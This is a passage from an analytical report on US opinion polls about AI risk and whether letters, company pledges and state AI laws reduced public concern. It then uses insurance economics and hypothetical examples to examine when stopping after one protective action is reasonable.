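Polls can show a trend only if they ask the same question each time, because a change in wording can look like a change in opinion. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 69% of independents said AI development was moving too fast. About three weeks later, 71% and 59% said so in response to a similar YouGov (2026) question. Concern probably didn't fall that quickly. The overall answers in the first poll add up to 100%, but about a fifth of independents in the second chose none of the three speeds, so the second question probably included a "not sure" option.

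Comparing results from different pollsters is even riskier. Around the time of its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026 only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. But Quinnipiac offered four options, and another 47% chose slowing down, so the lower figure doesn't show that support for a pause had halved.

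Three American survey series kept their wording nearly constant. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, though the 2021 wording was slightly different. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, and the latest results are in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks about AI's harm and good in people's day-to-day lives, and whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI. All figures in the table are percentages of adults.

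| Date | Event | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll: government not doing enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2021 | | 37 | | | |
| Dec 2022 | | 38 | | | |
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | | | | |
| Spring 2023 | | | 40 | | |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | | | | |
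| July 2023 | White House commitments | | | | |
| Aug 2023 | | 52 | | | |
| Spring 2024 | | | 31 | | |
| Aug 2024 | | 51 | | | |
| Spring 2025 | | | 31 | 44 | 69 |
| June 2025 | | 50 | | | |
| Sept 2025 | California's SB 53 signed | | | | |
| Oct 2025 | Superintelligence statement | | | | |
| Dec 2025 | New York's RAISE Act signed | | | | |
| Mar 2026 | | | | 55 | 74 |
| May 2026 | | | 39 | | |
| June 2026 | | 52 | | | |
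| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 signed | | | | |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI's pause begins | | | 53 | |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic announces delay | | | | |

In a longer but sparser series, Research!America (2026) asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its significant risks. The share choosing the risks also rose, from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026.

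### After the letters and pledges of 2023

The 14-point rise in concern that Pew measured came between December 2022 and early August 2023. Both letters and the White House commitments fall in that period, but so does most of the early excitement and alarm about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about two weeks before the December poll. The rise also isn't evidence against single-action bias among the signatories, because a letter can relieve the people who sign it while alarming the far larger number who only read about it.

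The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% in the year to spring 2024, as single-action bias would predict. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes most of the drop to people over 30. That year included the extinction statement, the White House commitments and the British summit. These events may have reassured the public, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

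Pew's figures make that argument harder to sustain. Its August 2023 poll began about ten days after the companies made their commitments, and it found concern at its highest level yet. A year later, concern was only one point lower. If the pledges had reassured people on the scale that Gallup's drop suggests, Pew's figure should have fallen more over that year. Much of the relief may have come by early August, and Pew's figure might otherwise have been even higher, but this can't be checked because nobody asked Pew's question in June.

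If pledges calmed people by making companies seem more responsible, trust should have risen while fear of harm fell. Gallup found that about 21% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2023 and about 23% in 2024, by which time fear of harm had fallen by nine points. Trust then rose to 31% in 2025 (Bentley-Gallup, 2025), but fear of harm did not change. Because the two changes came in different years, growing trust is a poor explanation for the fall.

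The rise in trust still deserves attention because Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions. But Gallup asked about businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets as well as OpenAI. By 2026 that trust had slipped to 27%. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

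### After the first state laws

Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, two states enacted their first laws on advanced AI, and the superintelligence statement received most of its publicity. Concern rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls and 8 in Gallup's. It rose by two points in Pew's, which could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference between Pew's two surveys is about 2.4 points.

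Much of the 11-point increase in Quinnipiac's polling may have come from people who had only just made up their minds, rather than from optimists who changed sides. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four, from 38% to 34%.

There is less evidence from the autumn. AP-NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, during OpenAI's pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought this, as did 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A single poll can't show whether concern had risen or fallen, and many respondents may not have known about the pause.

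The news that month could also have either reassured or frightened people. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Two September headlines, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), describe a further rise in concern, but Quinnipiac's question about daily life gave almost the same result as in March. None of the three main series has a reading from after Anthropic announced its delay.

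### Opposite movements by age

Pew's average has been nearly flat since 2023 because large changes cancelled out. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentage of each age group that was more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
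| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 points in three years, the longest steady decline in any of these figures. This could reflect people gradually worrying less as letters, pledges and laws accumulated. However, people of all ages could hear about those measures, and there is no obvious reason why they would reassure a 55-year-old but not a 70-year-old or a 25-year-old.

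The same age group also became slightly more pessimistic about work, with the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rising from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. They may have grown used to AI in daily life without becoming more hopeful about its effects. People near retirement also have less to lose if AI takes jobs in the 2040s.

### Concern about what?

The letters and state laws in this report mostly address catastrophic risks, but the poll questions in the table cover AI in general. Someone could stop worrying about extinction after signing a letter, start worrying about her job, and still give Pew the same answer as before.

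Worry about jobs has grown. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls. Saad (2026) reports for Gallup, in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, that the share of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

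RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of people named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, compared with 21% who named job losses. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was meant to keep electricity cheap or protect truck drivers' jobs, so people could have become more negative about AI even if they were completely satisfied with both laws.

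A repeated question about catastrophe would be the better test. Quinnipiac asked about catastrophe in September 2026 and found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is a high figure three years after the extinction statement, but without an earlier answer to the same question, there is no way to tell whether concern has risen or fallen.

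### Demand for regulation

Support for regulation can change independently of concern about AI. People may fear AI less because they expect the government to control it, or they may fear it greatly but think the government would only make things worse. The most useful questions compare what the government does with what people want, as in Wlezien's thermostat model.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has an unusually good comparison over time, because 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July 2026. For Pew's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked about confidence in the US government, and Fox News asked a similar question.

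| Question | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (Feb–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues) | 62% (2024) | 67% (Feb 2026) |
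| Confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly (Fox News, from RealClearPolling) | 39% (2023) | 36% (2026) |

None of these questions shows Americans becoming more satisfied. The Annenberg change isn't statistically significant, and no event in the long table falls between its two waves, so it mainly shows that demand for regulation was stable in a period without a new state law. Quinnipiac's rise is more relevant because California and New York passed their laws between its two polls. In the thermostat model, demand can rise after a new law only if people want more regulation than before or think existing rules have become weaker.

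Both could have happened here. AI systems became more capable, and President Trump ordered a legal challenge to state AI laws in December 2025. Many people probably also took "the government" to mean the federal government, which passed neither law. Pew's confidence question is also harder to interpret because a different president was in office in 2024. Democrats used to be less sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, but by 2026 they were more sceptical. This shift looks more like a judgement on the Trump administration than a response to SB 53.

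Some people who tell pollsters that AI needs regulation could accept a company's pledge as a substitute. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety first had a 12-point advantage over those that put innovation first, but proposals that gave authority to governments had an advantage of only about three points over those that left it to companies. People rated even the less popular options fairly well.

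### Concern without priority

The teacher's worry matters politically only if it affects what she does, and fear of AI doesn't seem to easily lead people to make it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their top two issues.

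These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about a third of the voters who prioritised AI, so this group was not much more likely than other voters to expect extinction, though rounding makes the estimate rough. Many in the group may care more about jobs or data centres.

Single-action bias could produce a gap like this if people had acted, felt better and moved on to other issues. But most of the voters who expected extinction have probably never signed a letter or called a legislator about AI. More likely, they don't know what they could do, don't fully believe their own answer, or have more pressing worries, such as paying this month's bills. How people rank issues is also only a rough guide to what they do, since someone who cares most about inflation might still take five minutes to write to a senator about AI.

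The Annenberg panel shows that attitudes to a specific proposal can change even when general opinion doesn't. In about four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country did not clearly change (42% to 39%). A campaign could gain or lose support for a particular demand without changing Pew's yearly figure.

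### Who had heard of the measures

People can't feel relieved by a law or pledge they have never heard of. The Annenberg researchers asked how much people had heard about AI in general, and 24% said a little or nothing at all. Few of those people are likely to know what the RAISE Act requires. The other 76% had heard at least a moderate amount, but it could have been about chatbots, layoffs or a nearby data centre.

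Quinnipiac's results also suggest that many people don't follow the industry closely. In March 2026, 46% said they didn't know enough to judge whether the people leading AI development represented their interests. Pew found in February that 44% of adults used ChatGPT but only 6% used Claude, Anthropic's model. A promise from Anthropic probably reached fewer people than the same promise from OpenAI would have, although people can know about a company without using its products.

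A poll about awareness would need to include some invented laws and pledges, because people sometimes claim to recognise things that don't exist. It should also ask what people think the real ones require, since someone who thinks SB 53 requires more than it does has more reason to relax.

### How much relief a national poll would miss

Even a strong effect can be invisible in polls if few people hear about the pledge. Suppose 10% of adults hear about it, and a fifth of the concerned people among them change their answer to Pew's question as a result. Concern would fall from 52% to about 51%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a single poll. If half of adults heard about the pledge, concern would fall by about five points, and Pew would probably detect it. The polls are therefore decent evidence against widespread relief, unless something else raised concern by a similar amount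 at the same time.

National polls can't show whether signing the superintelligence statement made people less concerned about AI. Even if all 134,015 signatures came from American adults, only about one adult in 2,000 would have signed. Pew's June 2026 sample of 3,488 people would then include about two signatories, too few to change the result even if both had lost all interest in AI after signing.

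The answers are also too coarse to measure most relief. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys and finds that many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37% did in Pew's latest poll. The other answers only record which feeling is stronger, so if the teacher was terrified before she signed and mildly uneasy afterwards, she would be "more concerned than excited" both times. Pew asks this question only about once a year, so it would miss relief that lasted a few weeks.

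The hardest problem in measuring how a law affects public concern is separating its effect from those of other events. New models, job cuts and warnings about rogue AI agents can all raise concern while a law lowers it. If bad news adds ten points and a law removes four, a poll shows a rise of six, and the law appears to have reassured nobody. If a law passes during a quiet year in which people would have become less worried anyway, it is just as easy to credit the law with the decline.

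Researchers could partly correct for the effect of national news by comparing Californians with other Americans before and after SB 53. But a sample the size of Pew's has only about 400 Californians, so two polls could reliably detect a fall in California's concern only if it were at least ten points relative to other states. The law may also have reassured people elsewhere, which would make the difference between states smaller.

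Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as in the Annenberg panel, would help if the questions covered signing letters and hearing of pledges. But if 2% of the panel's 1,241 repeat participants had signed something about AI, there would be only about 25 signatories to study. A campaign could learn more by inviting a random part of its mailing list to sign, then asking the whole list a month later how worried they were, because the invited and uninvited people would have seen the same news.

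## When stopping after one action is reasonable

Someone who takes one step against a risk and then stops has made a mistake only if a further step was worth the time, money or effort. Researchers studying single-action bias mostly count the steps people took, without working out what the next one would have required of them or how much it would have helped.

### What the next step is worth

Suppose a farmer expects to lose an average of $4,000 a year to bad weather, and each protective measure halves whatever expected loss remains. The first measure saves him $2,000 a year, the second $1,000 and the third $500. His total cost is what he pays for the measures plus the expected loss that is left:

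| Measures taken | Expected loss left | Total cost at $1,200 per measure | Total cost at $900 per measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $3,200 | $2,900 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $3,400 | $2,800 |
| 3 | $500 | $4,100 | $3,200 |

He should stop after one measure if each costs $1,200, because the second would cost $200 more than it saves, but he should take two if each costs $900. The loss remaining after one measure is $2,000 at either price, so an observer who knows only that half the danger is left can't tell whether he stopped too soon.

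The mistake costs him $100 a year. If each measure cost $100, he should take five, and stopping at one would cost him $1,475 a year. Single-action bias therefore does the most harm when further steps are cheap and still useful.

A farmer who could lose his farm after one terrible season might sensibly pay $1,200 for the second measure too, even if it would reduce his average losses by less than that. To show that the Illinois farmers were biased, Weber would have needed to know what a second measure would have cost each of them and how much it would have protected them.

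### When one measure replaces another

The example assumes that the second measure works equally well whichever measure came first, but often it doesn't. Two measures are substitutes if having one makes the other less worthwhile, and complements if it makes the other more worthwhile.

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. A homeowner worried about fire can buy insurance, install sprinklers to limit the damage (self-insurance), or replace old wiring to make a fire less likely (self-protection). Insurance and sprinklers are substitutes, because both reduce what a fire would cost the owner. Insurance and new wiring can be substitutes or complements. According to *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012), this depends largely on whether insurers charge safer customers less.

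Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2016), in *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, give a rule for combining insurance with self-insurance. If a dollar buys $10 of insurance cover, a homeowner should spend money on sprinklers until the last dollar prevents only $10 of fire damage, and then consider insuring the remaining risk. If the last dollar he wants to spend on sprinklers still prevents more than $10 of damage, he should buy no insurance. Relying on one measure can therefore be the best choice even for a cautious person.

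The same reasoning applies to farmers. A grain store lets a farmer keep part of a good harvest to sell after a bad one, so it can replace some crop insurance. Irrigation makes a failed crop less likely, which may also reduce the need for insurance. Even if the Argentine correlations between these protections were reliable, they could have arisen because farmers compared costs. Researchers could test this by offering cheaper insurance to farmers who already have grain stores. Farmers who had gone without insurance after comparing costs should buy it once the price is low enough, while those who had stopped worrying should respond much less.

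In a laboratory experiment, Pannequin and colleagues let people protect themselves against a loss with insurance, self-insurance or both, at six insurance tariffs. When insurance cost more per unit, people bought less and spent more on self-insurance, as the theory predicts. But they adjusted less than they should have and kept their total protection about the same. People who aim for a fixed amount of protection might stop after one large measure even if they are as worried as before, and so miss a second measure that was well worth taking.

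*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies Ehrlich and Becker's distinctions to the ways countries protect themselves. For AI, mandatory safety tests are meant to make a disaster less likely, and an emergency plan for shutting models down is meant to limit the damage. A legislature that has passed a strong testing law could reasonably settle for a simpler emergency plan, but a weak testing law would not justify doing so.

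### Insured homeowners who kept protecting themselves

If insurance replaces protective measures, insured people should spend less on protecting their homes. Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020), in *Behavioral motivations for self-insurance under different disaster risk insurance schemes*, tested this online with 2,111 Dutch homeowners in areas exposed to river floods. Participants imagined owning a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of a flood each year. A flood would cause 50,000 units of damage in an invented currency. Participants could spend nothing, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 units to reduce that damage. Spending 5,000 reduced it to about 30,000.

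The researchers randomly gave 300 people compulsory insurance, which covered all but 5% of the damage, and gave 261 people none. The insured spent an average of 4,743 on protection and the uninsured 5,100, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95% interval in which the insured spent between about 1,270 less and 560 more than the uninsured. Insurance may therefore have reduced spending on protection by as much as a quarter, but it clearly didn't eliminate it.

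Judged by expected losses alone, the uninsured should have spent 1,000 and the insured nothing. Caution could explain why the uninsured spent more, but it can't explain the insured's spending, because a flood would have cost them 2,500 at most. They may have answered as they would for their real homes, where a flood also destroys things that money can't replace. Mistakes also cost participants little, since the researchers paid the final balance (up to €650) to only one randomly chosen person.

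The experiment shows that having one form of protection doesn't always stop people from adding another, even when they should stop. It is weaker evidence about Weber's explanation, because people with compulsory insurance hadn't taken any action that could relieve their worry, and participants' worry about floods at their real homes didn't predict what they spent in the game.

Other participants could choose whether to buy insurance. Those who bought it spent more on protection than those who declined (4,478 compared with 3,406), but cautious people probably tend to do both. Among people with compulsory insurance, a premium discount for protective measures raised average spending from 4,743 to 5,858. This fits the idea that the right rewards can make insurance and protection work together.

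The result seems to conflict with the substitution that Pannequin and colleagues found. One reason may be that floods are rare, since an earlier laboratory experiment by Mol and other researchers found that insurance discouraged protection less when losses were unlikely. Timing may also matter. *Protecting against disaster risks* (2019) reports that, among more than 1,000 New York City homeowners surveyed after Hurricane Sandy, those with insurance were more likely to have taken measures well before a flood threatened, but less likely to take emergency measures when one was imminent. As in other surveys, insured and uninsured homeowners may have differed in other ways.

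### Whether worry fell too far

We should test worry separately, by comparing how much it fell with how much the person had reason to think the risk fell. If someone relaxes because every expert wrongly says a danger has passed, her relief is reasonable even though she is mistaken about the danger.

The numbers below are made up. In each case, the Ohio teacher starts out equally worried and has reason to think there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster in her lifetime.

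| What happens | Fall in her worry | Risk she has reason to see afterwards | Fall in that risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She signs a letter | 40% | just under 10% | almost none |
| A law with regular inspections passes | 20% | 8% | 20% |
| A company makes a safety pledge | 40% | 9% | 10% |

Her relief after the law is reasonable. The pledge would reduce the risk by 40% if the company kept it, but she has reason to think the chance of that is only one in four, so her worry should have fallen much less. Her own signature on the letter changes almost nothing. Some relief would still make sense if she also learned from the letter that millions of people wanted a law, and that a law was therefore more likely to pass.

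A 40% lower score on a worry scale doesn't necessarily mean 40% less worry. Researchers could address this by telling a comparison group that experts had lowered their estimate of the risk from 10% to 9%. If the pledge calmed people far more than this news did, it calmed them too much. Researchers would also need to know how worried people were to begin with, because a large drop might bring a terrified person's worry down to a sensible level.

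Too much relief doesn't prove that stopping was wrong. The teacher could be far too calm and still have no further step worth taking, or she could be as worried as she should be and still put off a phone call worth making.

### Reasons for doing no more

The teacher might say that she has no time, since an hour spent on AI is an hour she can't spend on her pupils or her family. This is a good reason not to volunteer every weekend, but a poor reason to skip a ten-minute call if she would otherwise spend that time on something she cares about less.

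She might also say that one call won't change anything. If a call has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether a law passes, and the law would prevent 1,000 deaths on average, the call saves a thousandth of a life on average. If she values a life at $10 million, roughly what American regulators assume, the call is worth $10,000. If the chance is one in a billion, the call is worth $10, and she might reasonably do something else.

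The answer also depends on whose safety she counts. Her share of the benefit, which is spread over the whole American population, is worth far less than a cent even at the better odds. Her defence therefore works if she cares only about protecting herself, but fails if she cares about other people and the vote might be close. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate doesn't have this problem, because he gets most of the benefit himself.

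The best defence of someone who stops after one action may be that she relies on people who know more than she does. Hardly anyone inspects the bridges they cross or tests the medicines they take. In the Dutch experiment, people who trusted that the dikes were well maintained were willing to pay slightly less for flood insurance, which is sensible if the dikes are in good condition.

Relying on a protection is reasonable only if someone checks whether it works and can act when it doesn't. The 2023 White House commitments had no monitoring system, which is a reason not to rely on them. Illinois's law requires outside audits, but they don't start until 2028, so they are no reason to relax about what companies do before then.

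Relying on regulators can also be self-defeating. If voters leave the matter to legislators who are waiting for voters to show concern, neither group acts. The teacher's trust would then be misplaced even if the officials were competent and honest.

### Mistaken about the danger or calm despite knowing it

Worry can fall too far for two reasons. In the pledge example, the teacher may think the company is certain to keep its promise, and so mistakenly believe the risk has fallen by 40%. Her feelings then match her belief. Or she may know that the risk has fallen by only 10% and feel 40% less worried anyway.

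Accurate information can correct the first mistake. In the thermostat model, it would correct someone who overestimates a weak law, and it may have done the same in the energy-default experiment.

Only the second case fits Weber's account of worry relief. Weber argues that when people's feelings conflict with their analysis, they usually act on their feelings. Her example is people with phobias, who know that avoiding what they fear doesn't help them but can't stop. Single-action bias would be the reverse, in which someone knows a danger remains but no longer feels worried about it.

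Researchers who randomly invite some people to sign a letter could tell the two explanations apart by asking everyone how worried they are and how large they think the risk is. If the invited group is less worried and thinks the risk is smaller, a false belief may explain the calm. If the invited group is less worried but rates the risk as high as everyone else does, the result fits Weber's account.

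The researchers should ask these questions before giving anyone new information. If they gave the information first and worry returned, they couldn't tell whether they had corrected a belief or just revived a feeling.

Even this test might miss some cases, because signing could first relieve people's worry, and feeling calm may then lead them to conclude that the danger is small. To detect this, the researchers could then give both groups the same accurate estimate and check that everyone had accepted it. If the people invited to sign were still calmer, a false belief could no longer be the reason.

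A campaign can correct a false belief by explaining what a law or pledge leaves undone, but that may not help someone who already knows this and still feels calm. It might work better to put a request to call her senator on the page where she signs, so that she sees it before she feels relieved.
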